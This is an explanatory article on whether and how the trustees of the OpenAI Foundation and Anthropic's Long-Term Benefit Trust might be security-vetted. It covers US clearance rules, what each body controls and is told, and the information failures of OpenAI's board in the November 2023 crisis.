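# Security vetting of trustees of nonprofit and mission-driven AI governance bodies

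## Trustees, security clearances and why the two now meet

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers of artificial intelligence, both answer to bodies that exist to serve a public mission. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's operating company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) uses its special class of shares, the Class T stock, to elect a majority of the company's board. "Trustee" below means a member of either body, except where the legal difference matters.

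Vetting means any inquiry, whether by a government, a company or a private investigator, into whether a person is fit to hold sensitive information or power. The US government's version, the security clearance, is decades old and covers people who handle state secrets. Nobody appears to have published a scheme for vetting the trustees of AI companies. The usable rules come mostly from defence contracting, and they apply to AI governance bodies only by analogy unless the company itself takes on classified work.

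The question became pressing in 2026, as the government and AI companies began to share more with each other. In June, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). According to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, it gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies that would include shared threat intelligence, joint simulated-attack exercises and help with vetting personnel. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a new process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI, with many of its details still confidential. If government secrets reach these companies, someone has to decide whether the people at the top may see them.

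### Directors, trustees and nonprofit directors

A company's board of directors supervises the business and hires or dismisses its chief executive. Stockholders normally elect the directors, who owe their duties to the company and, through it, to the stockholders. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh the interests of people its conduct affects and a public purpose written into its charter.

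A trustee ordinarily holds property for particular people, the beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustee mishandles it. A purpose trust has no such beneficiaries. Its trustees hold property to advance a purpose, so someone else must be able to enforce the trust. In the LTBT's case, the property is the Class T stock. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design the arrangement, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the power to enforce it belongs to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The parties who can take a trustee to court therefore come from the same groups that the trustee is supposed to check.

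A nonprofit corporation has no owners, so no stockholder can vote its directors out. The board usually fills its own vacancies, and a state attorney general polices the charity's use of its assets. The LTBT borrows from this model by having its sitting trustees appoint their successors. The nonprofit board and the LTBT each have power over their AI company mainly through choosing who sits on that company's board.

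### Independence from whom

A trustee may need to be independent of management, investors and the government, but a rule that makes trustees more independent of one can make them less independent of another.

Trustees choose the directors who supervise management, yet they depend on management for most of what they know about the company. Anthropic's trustees have never been fully separate from the company, which picked the first of them. Anthropic says the existing trustees choose later ones "in consultation with" the company. If the company's security staff also ran background checks on trustees, executives would hold files on the people who can replace the board that supervises them.

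Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", and the Class T stock carries no economic rights. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the aim is to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. This insulation has mattered more since Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the company's governance structure.

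The government buys from AI companies, regulates them and at times opposes them in court. NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that observers largely read this provision as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic. A trustee may have to choose between a director who would keep such a limit and one who would drop it, and the agency that grants clearances is part of a government with an interest in that choice.

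Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) raises a different worry, that the trust is already too close to the state. Richard Fontaine, one of the four trustees at the time, runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. An affiliation is weak evidence of how a trustee will vote, and Anthropic openly wants national security expertise on the trust. Still, a trustee can have ties to the security agencies without holding a clearance, and a policy that covers only clearances would miss those ties.

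### How a US clearance works

Nobody can apply for a clearance on their own. A federal agency or a company that does classified work must sponsor the person, on the ground that their role requires access to classified information. A trustee therefore cannot apply for a clearance simply as a precaution.

The candidate fills in a long questionnaire, for decades the Standard Form 86, about past homes and jobs, relatives and contacts abroad, foreign travel, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Investigators check the answers against records and interview people who know the candidate. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency does most of this work. It is trying to have AI make very small decisions and then bring them to a human, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025),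 a study of how the government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis, found that existing clearance mechanisms do not adequately support bringing them in at short notice. LTBT trustees serve one-year terms, so a slow investigation could use up much of a first term.

Officials then weigh the findings against common guidelines, called SEAD 4, whose concerns include foreign influence, foreign preference and financial trouble. If the decision is favourable, the person receives a personnel clearance. *Acronyms and Definitions*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations' rules for cleared contractors, defines this as a finding that someone is eligible, on security grounds, for access to classified information up to a certain level. The levels reflect the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential information, serious damage for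 Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Automated record checks continue while the person remains eligible, and the government can withdraw the clearance.

To see classified information, a person who is eligible for access must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, which an authorised holder of the information decides case by case. For contractors, need to know is defined narrowly, and the recipient must require the information for tasks or services essential to a classified contract or programme. Choosing directors is hard to describe that way, so a trustee with a Top Secret clearance might still have no right to see most of what the company's cleared engineers see. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency.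 His former post does not give him a need to know as a director.

A facility clearance is a separate decision about an organisation, despite its name. It makes a company eligible for access to classified information at a certain level, but does not automatically entitle it to store any. It matters for trustees because the government examines who controls a company before granting one, and people with enough influence over the company must either hold clearances themselves or agree to be formally excluded.

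### Classified information and company secrets

Only federal officials with written authority can make the initial decision to classify information. Contractors may carry an existing classification over into a new document, but they cannot create one. If a company finds that its model can help design a pathogen, the finding is not classified just because it is dangerous. The main exception is nuclear information. The Atomic Energy Act covers all data on the design of atomic weapons, and the government has long treated such data as "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

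Most of what a frontier AI company guards is sensitive company information, meaning unclassified information whose leak would do harm. It includes model weights (the numerical values that determine how a model behaves), reports of security incidents and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) lists the ability to find unknown software vulnerabilities and write working exploits with little human help among the risks of advanced models. A report on how well an unreleased model does this would be very useful to an attacker, and a trustee needs no security clearance to read it. The government's category for unclassified material that needs careful handling, controlled unclassified information, excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and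 neither received from an agency nor produced for one.

Export law can still restrict access when no clearance is involved. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) reports that on June 12, 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, even one inside the United States, could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, including for its own foreign employees. The controls would presumably have covered a foreign trustee too. Commerce lifted them on June 30.

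| Information | Who decides that it needs protection | What a trustee needs before seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classified information | Federal officials with written authority; for nuclear weapons data, the Atomic Energy Act | A personnel clearance, a nondisclosure agreement and a need to know |
| Controlled unclassified information | The government, by law, regulation or general policy | No clearance, but the government's handling rules apply |
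| Export-controlled technology | The Commerce or State Department | No clearance; a foreign national may need a licence |
| Sensitive company information | The company | Whatever the company and the trustees have agreed |

The rows can overlap. Technology that a company regards as its own secret may also fall under export controls.

### Why anyone would target a trustee

Trustees have little reason to access model weights, but their power to change who runs the company could make them targets for a foreign intelligence service or a competitor. An outsider who wanted a weaker security programme or a friendlier chief executive could try to recruit a trustee, put pressure on one through money or family, or feed the whole body false reports about a director. There are few trustees to target; the LTBT has five seats. There appears to be no public case of such an attempt on a trustee, so the evidence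 has to come from cases involving staff.

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder in a conference room, plugged into the back of a television and wrapped in toilet paper. Federal agents arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations or trying to, as ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported. OpenAI saw no sign that he had improperly obtained weights, source code or customer data. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) adds that, according to a court filing, he used an internal AI tool to look up which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He also kept in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to hire him for a new AI company in Saudi Arabia. The charge is unproven,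 and the complaint doesn't explain why he wanted the recordings. If the allegations are right, he was after senior people's conversations and travel plans, and trustees have plenty of both.

Senior people also learn where an organisation's security is weak. Five people familiar with the matter told reporters that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT launched in 2022.

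The companies have responded by watching their employees more closely. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to Ma (2026) in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*. Constantin reports that the company says it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, and that it has warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Programmes like these cover employees, and trustees are not employees. The federal definition of an "insider" at a contractor also excludes uncleared trustees, because it covers only cleared personnel.

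Trustees are useful as overseers because they stand outside both the company and the state. The gap exists because serious vetting brings them closer to one or the other, since someone has to ask the questions, keep the answers and make the decision.

### Clear, vet in another way, or exclude

Requiring a security clearance protects classified information and lets a cleared trustee oversee the company's work that involves it, as far as need-to-know rules permit. But it also gives a government agency a say over who can do the whole of a trustee's job, and the agency can reverse its decision after the trustee has taken office. The agency assesses whether the trustee can be trusted with state secrets, not whether they are loyal to the company's mission.

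Another kind of vetting leaves the decision with a private body, which could be the trust or foundation itself, an outside firm or the company. It is meant to protect sensitive company information and the integrity of the trustee's vote. Just Security proposes a graded version for foreign staff at AI companies. Most would face only checks of immigration status and watch lists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would also have their contacts with certain countries reviewed. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would be vetted continuously under criteria close to the government's own. Because this scale is based on access, many trustees would land near the bottom, even though the harm a compromised vote could do would justify placing them near the top. A scheme for trustees would therefore have to consider their power as well as their access.

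NSPM-11 offers help with personnel vetting that falls between a clearance and a private check. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the counterintelligence details and give the company only a recommendation on access. Vetting a trustee this way would draw on information no private investigator can get, and it would also give the government a role again in choosing overseers.

Exclusion means formally recording that a trustee will not have access to classified information, which contractors do through an exclusion resolution passed by their governing body. It protects classified information without an investigation of the trustee, and it leaves no clearance that an agency could threaten to revoke. However, the trustee must then judge directors partly on work that he or she cannot see. Exclusion also does not protect model weights, incident reports or dangerous-capability results,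 which are not normally classified, and it does not make the trustee harder to bribe or mislead. An excluded trustee may therefore still need private vetting, and one body can include both cleared members and excluded members it has vetted itself.

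## What the OpenAI and Anthropic bodies control and what they are told

How closely to vet a trustee depends on the trustee's powers and the information needed to use them well. Anthropic's trustees help choose the company's board but do not sit on it. Most directors of the OpenAI Foundation have also sat on the board of the company they oversee, which gives them more information and less distance from management.

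### Anthropic's trustees

The trust has five seats and, at last report, four trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine, the think-tank head mentioned above, once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, joined in July 2026, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October.

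The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. It was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

Stubbs has the most direct documented link to government security work, as a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists that, as Kahn notes, advises the US government on defence and technology. Fontaine's background is in foreign policy, and Bernanke worked on monetary policy in government. These roles do not show whether any of the three has a clearance today.

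Anthropic also wants AI safety expertise on the trust, but none of the four current trustees made a career in it. The founding group of 2023 included Paul Christiano, who had started the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group. Only Shah remains from that group. The current trustees probably rely more on briefings than Christiano would have, so it matters a good deal who writes them.

Turnover has been quick. Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment in January 2026, and he moved to the company about seven months later. Nothing suggests that the move was improper, but a trustee who takes an executive job brings to it what they learned as an overseer. A vetting scheme would need a rule for job talks between sitting trustees and the company.

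When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it said that its trustees are "compensated only for their time and service", but the announcement doesn't give the amount. A modest fee would probably not make a former Federal Reserve chairman more lenient with management, though a large one might influence another trustee.

A majority of the trustees in office must approve a new trustee, so when there are four, two can block a candidate. Trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. Zinner reports that the trust must also give advance notice of an appointment to the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic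 is one because of the trust's power over the board. Amodei therefore learns who is about to join the body that oversees her before the appointment takes effect. The notice gives the company a chance to raise a security concern about a candidate, but not the power to veto the appointment.

### What the Class T share can do

When the trust began, it could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and Morley and colleagues described a schedule that would raise that number to three. The board now has seven seats, and since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of them. Its Class T stock is now a single share with no expiry date.

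The trust has the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board, but it has not always had one in place. Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust became a majority for the first time in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026). That left three directors elected by the trust (Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and, by elimination, the former White House official Chris Liddell) and three elected by other stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, provided he sat on the board and had no conflict of interest. The trust therefore had no majority for about five months while the company prepared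 to go public.

The trust can remove the directors it elects, but not the other three. Zinner adds that filling one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. The trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats on its own.

Outside those elections, the Class T share has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company denies in its S-1 that trustees have authority over day-to-day management or strategy. A trustee who thinks a launch is reckless can advise against it and urge the directors to stop it. If the directors refuse, the trust can replace the ones it elected, but the new directors would still have to win a board vote to stop the launch.

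Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as more powerful than this, able to block important company decisions under undisclosed terms. The article appeared four days before the S-1, whose cover page describes no such veto. The article most likely means that the trust can block a decision through the directors it elects.

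Anthropic expected the trust's power over directors to affect security. In its 2023 announcement, it said the trust could ensure that leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to protect them against attacks by nation states, instead of putting a first-to-market launch above everything else. Anthropic did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. The trustees also have a small public platform. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary from the trust, and the company plans to publish such a report every year.

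### What Anthropic's trustees are told

The Class T stock has carried a right to notice from the start. In 2023 Anthropic said the right covered actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. loops, who read the pre-listing charter, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and of a majority of the company's shares. The notice presumably exists so that the trust can act through its directors before a deal is done.

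This works for events that happen on a specific date. If Anthropic's security worsened slowly, or staff played down a series of small incidents, there would be no single action to give notice of, and the trustees would have to find out some other way.

Anthropic's trustees seem to be told more than the charter requires. The Financial Times has reported that they get advance notice of launches, meet regularly with the company's leadership and had a part in the limited release of its Mythos model. That is the best public evidence that they influence decisions about models as well as the choice of directors. In the Bernanke announcement, Anthropic likewise described the trustees as advising the board and leadership on critical decisions, especially those involving AI's risks and effects on society.

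But a habit of consulting trustees is weaker than a right to information. The account of the charter by loops does not mention ordinary product launches, so a future chief executive who disliked consulting the trustees might be free to tell them less.

The Mythos episode also shows how much information a trustee may need. To advise well on whether to release a model to a few customers or to everyone, a trustee would want to know what the model could do for an attacker, how the safeguards held up in testing and how well the chosen customers could protect their access. Nearly all of this is sensitive company information. If an intelligence agency had warned the company that a particular foreign group was trying to get the model, that warning might decide the question, and it could well be classified.

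Trustees could also get information from the directors they elect. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and KSL reports that in October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust. They presumably see test results and incident reports that no trustee sees. But directors owe the company confidentiality and cannot simply pass board papers to whoever elected them. Delaware's Court of Chancery has accepted that a stockholder with a representative on a board may sometimes have access to what that representative learns. No court appears to have applied this to directors elected by a purpose trust, so a written agreement between the trust and the company would be a safer basis for sharing information.

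The trust is also a stockholder, and Delaware law lets stockholders inspect certain company records for a proper purpose. Since lawmakers narrowed this right in 2025, it has mostly covered formal documents such as board minutes and materials given to directors. The trust could presumably use this right if management stopped cooperating, but the process would be slow, might end in court, and would be of little use in the week before a launch.

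### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

Since the beginning, large enough supermajorities of stockholders have been able to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included these "failsafe" provisions because it considered the trust an experiment and, as it said in 2023, few people get such a design right the first time. The required majorities were to rise as the trust gained power.

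AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that an earlier version of the charter allowed joint action by either holders of 85% of the general voting power or a combination of preferred stockholders, including those with 75% of the votes in most of the voting preferred stock. AI Lab Watch thought these terms matched Anthropic's public description poorly and suggested that the description might refer to the trust agreement instead.

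Anthropic has since amended the charter. In the version that loops read in October 2026, other stockholders could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. A separate voting agreement, which loops noted might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways, was not public either.

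The listing then gave Anthropic's seven co-founders a controlling vote. Their limited liability company received the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally, and issuing more shares does not dilute it. That is enough to elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Members of the public who buy Class A shares split the other 49.9%.

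The big corporate investors have even less say. According to Zinner's account of the prospectus, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google held 13.4%, but both held Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one. Both companies also supply Anthropic with computing capacity. Suppliers' contracts give them rights over financing and unpaid rent that their shares do not, though Zinner points out that having these rights is not evidence that anyone has used them to apply pressure.

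According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders cannot overrule the trust alone, but they can together with the employees. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock and presumably take part by voting it. Anthropic states on the cover of the S-1 that this stock votes only on certain limited matters.

This gives insiders control of the override. The founders include the chief executive and the president, whose work the trust's directors supervise. The founders do need the employees' support, which restrains them because staff who joined Anthropic for its mission might refuse to strip the trustees of power after a dispute about safety. But many of those employees also own shares, so a trustee who wanted to delay a profitable model could not count on their support.

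If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. He also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right about both, the case for vetting trustees carefully will get stronger as the founders leave.

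Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone not bound by its mission acquires the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. This offers some protection in that case, but much less if someone has bribed or misled the share's rightful holders.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI adopted its present structure on October 28, 2025, when its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. After the restructuring, the Foundation held about 26% of the company's equity, slightly less than Microsoft. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through special governance rights that let it appoint every director and remove them at any time, regardless of the size of its stake.

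The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan. Delaware set out its terms in a statement of no objection, and California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. These terms are OpenAI's closest equivalent to Anthropic's Class T provisions on what trustees control and are told.

Bret Taylor, a software executive, chaired the Foundation's board when the restructuring closed. Among the other directors were:

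- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whom an earlier version of this board briefly dismissed in November 2023
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation
- Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University
- Paul Nakasone, the retired general
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor
- Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive

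Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, resigned the following month. Nakasone has the clearest record in government security, having led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command until 2024. As with Anthropic's trustees, his career does not show what clearance he holds now.

Everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, so most of its members would be voting on their own seats if they considered removing the company's directors. Delaware's terms gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, counting Kolter's position, who did not sit on the company's board. Two is a small number if the point is to have outsiders judge the company's directors.

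Unlike Anthropic's trust, the Foundation can require safeguards before a model is released or halt the release, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. It holds this power through its Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chaired at the restructuring and which stayed with the nonprofit under the Delaware terms. When OpenAI's company directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

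The committee can stop a launch, so it needs reliable information quickly, and the terms partly provide for this. Its chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and the board's committees as a non-voting observer. The chair also receives everything that directors regularly receive, plus any other material they get on safety and security. OpenAI had already said in September 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee would receive reports on monitoring after release.

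The Foundation as a whole has access to the company's research, models and employees in order to advance the mission. Access to employees could be especially valuable, since the staff who ran a test can explain doubts that a summary for directors leaves out. But the observer's rights belong to the committee's chair, so a second director who stayed off the company's board would need a separate arrangement to see the same papers.

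The attorneys general are the main outside check on the Foundation and can go to court if it neglects its charitable purpose. Delaware's terms also entitle its attorney general to advance notice of significant corporate governance changes. Neither office reviews each model launch. Ordinarily, the rest of the Foundation's board is best placed to overrule the Safety and Security Committee, because a board can usually change the membership of its own committees. Those directors are mostly the same people who run the company's board, and in October 2025 they included the company's chief executive.

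### The information each power requires

Most of the information in the table is sensitive company information. Classified material could still be relevant to several of the powers, especially when a decision depends on who is trying to steal a model or what a foreign government could do with it.

| Power | Information needed to use it well | How it reaches the people who hold the power |
| --- | --- | --- |
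| Anthropic's trust elects and removes up to four of seven directors | How each director has handled safety and security; test results and incident reports that show whether the board asked the right questions | Meetings with leadership; whatever its directors may share; inspection of formal records as a last resort |
| Anthropic's trust appoints and renews trustees | Candidates' finances, foreign ties, other employers and dealings with the company | The trustees' own enquiries and consultation with the company |
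| Anthropic's trustees advise on major decisions, such as a limited release | What the model could do for an attacker, how well the safeguards work and who would get access | Advance notice of launches and regular meetings, by the Financial Times's account |
| Anthropic's trust responds to a planned transfer of a capable model or of most of the company's shares | Who the recipient is, who controls it and how well it could protect the model | Advance notice, under the charter in force before the listing |
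| The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors | How directors weighed the mission against profit; an account of their work from someone other than themselves | Mostly through members who sit on both boards; access to company employees |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requires safeguards or halts a release | Full test results before launch, staff disagreements about them, known security weaknesses and current threats | Briefings from leadership; the chair's right to attend company board meetings and receive directors' papers |

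## What the November 2023 OpenAI crisis showed about board access to information

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it lacked reliable information about the company and could not explain its decision to employees. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gained its current information rights only later.

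Nothing in the public record suggests that the dispute involved classified information or that a director leaked company secrets. The dispute is relevant to vetting because even a trustworthy director can be unaware of what the company is doing.

### From dismissal to reinstatement

The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo (of Quora), Helen Toner (an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University) and Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, in *OpenAI #12*, of an investigation by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, the board had once had nine members, but Altman let three allies leave without replacing them.

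Those departures mattered because Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but thought it unfeasible while most of the board was clearly friendly to Altman. He said so under oath in October 2025, in a deposition for a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival AI business. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces part of his testimony. Musk claims that Altman and Brockman abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich themselves, and a jury in Oakland heard the case in spring 2026. The testimony is the most detailed public evidence about the crisis, though lawyers on each side chose their questions to help their clients.

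Fortune (2023) and later statements by OpenAI give this order of events:

- Friday, November 17: Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. Brockman then quit the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.
- November 18 and 19: Altman discussed a return with directors. Late on Sunday Microsoft, which had pledged to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, announced that he and Brockman would lead a new research team there.
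- Monday, November 20: About 700 employees, nearly the whole staff, threatened to leave unless the board stepped down and reinstated Altman.
- Tuesday, November 21: The board agreed to rehire him. D'Angelo stayed on, Bret Taylor became chair and Lawrence Summers took a seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

Altman himself did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

### The launch of ChatGPT

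OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner told a podcast in May 2024, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired in bombshell*). She repeated the claim under oath. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that she said this had not surprised her because she was used to the board not being very informed.

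Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern that a launch of that size went ahead without anyone telling the board. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among*). But Toner had given much the same account two years earlier.

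In 2024, Altman told a United Nations conference that he disagreed with Toner's "recollection of events" and declined to go through her claims line by line, SHOOTonline reported. Taylor and Summers wrote in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Neither reply includes a claim that anyone told the board before the release.

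Taylor and Summers have a point, because few people expected the launch to matter much. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of Altman, reproduces their reply in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* and concedes that the omission would have been a serious process failure, but not that big a deal, if it had been an isolated incident. The board's problem was that management alone decided what was important enough to tell it, and in this case management misjudged.

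Directors cannot ask about a product they don't know exists, but they could have asked at every meeting for a list of all public releases planned for the next few months, including those that management considered minor. A rule requiring notice of any new way for the public to use a model would have covered ChatGPT, while a rule limited to new models would not have, because the underlying model was not new.

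### Ownership of the Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young AI companies. Toner has said that Altman did not tell the board he owned the fund, even though he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Hagey also reported this omission.

According to Lopatto and Field (2026), Altman said at the trial that he had temporarily been the fund's general partner, the party that controls it, because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity. He said that giving the position to anyone else would have had adverse tax consequences and that he never received any money from the fund. This answers the suspicion that he was profiting from it, but does not establish that he told the other directors, and a board may need to know about an arrangement even if it is harmless.

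Zilis described a related worry about Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. OpenAI was considering a deal with Helion, which did not yet have a product. Altman testified at the trial that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). At least on Helion, the objection seems to have been more to the deal itself than to any concealment.

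This was probably the easiest gap for a director to close. The board could have required every director and senior executive to list each year the entities they owned, controlled or managed, including any they held on OpenAI's behalf. A lawyer could then have compared the answers with the fund's legal documents. Asking only about financial interests would not have been enough, because someone who controls a fund but expects no profit from it could honestly answer that they had none. OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024.

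### What the board heard about safety reviews

Toner also made a more serious accusation, that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes (South China Morning Post, *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman, says board learned*). One was a joint safety board that OpenAI ran with Microsoft to approve new models and features before release. Three incidents involving the joint board have become public.

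In the winter of 2022, Altman told directors that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting. Microsoft also tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. Windows Central, also drawing on the Journal, reported that an outside director learned of this from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended.

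The remaining incident concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. Hagey reported that Altman told Murati the legal department had said the model did not need to go through the joint safety board, and that the company's top lawyer denied saying so. Sutskever, relying on what Murati told him, included this in a memo to the outside directors. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about it in 2025, he said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one.

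Altman does not appear to have answered the GPT-4 and India claims in detail. At the trial he attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown of trust, and would not accept that he had lied to the board. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert on nonprofits, was asked to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told people that none was necessary. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer said a board could not accept this, even if the model proved safe. Sutskever's evidence leaves the assumed facts uncertain.

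A director could have checked the claim about the three enhancements by asking the joint safety board for its decisions in writing. Delaware law, which governed OpenAI's nonprofit, lets directors inspect a corporation's books and records for purposes reasonably related to their role, so OpenAI's directors had some right to see such documents. That right would have been little help with the India test, because the directors would have needed a reason to ask about India, and for that they needed employees who were willing to talk to them.

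### How evidence from senior staff reached the directors

Toner testified that the events leading directly to Altman's dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about him. An outside director, most likely D'Angelo, then asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. Sutskever produced a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

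Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, in a disappearing email. He feared that it would leak, and that Altman would "find a way to make them disappear" if he learned of the discussions. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, who also had reason to be cautious. According to Hagey, after Murati criticised Altman's management, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board.

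The outside directors were therefore relying heavily on two executives who were accusing their own boss, Altman. Both had disagreements with him about their own work. Hagey reported that Sutskever began looking to replace Altman after Altman promised the direction of research to both him and another scientist, Jakub Pachocki. These disagreements were a good reason to check the executives' complaints, though they did not make the complaints false.

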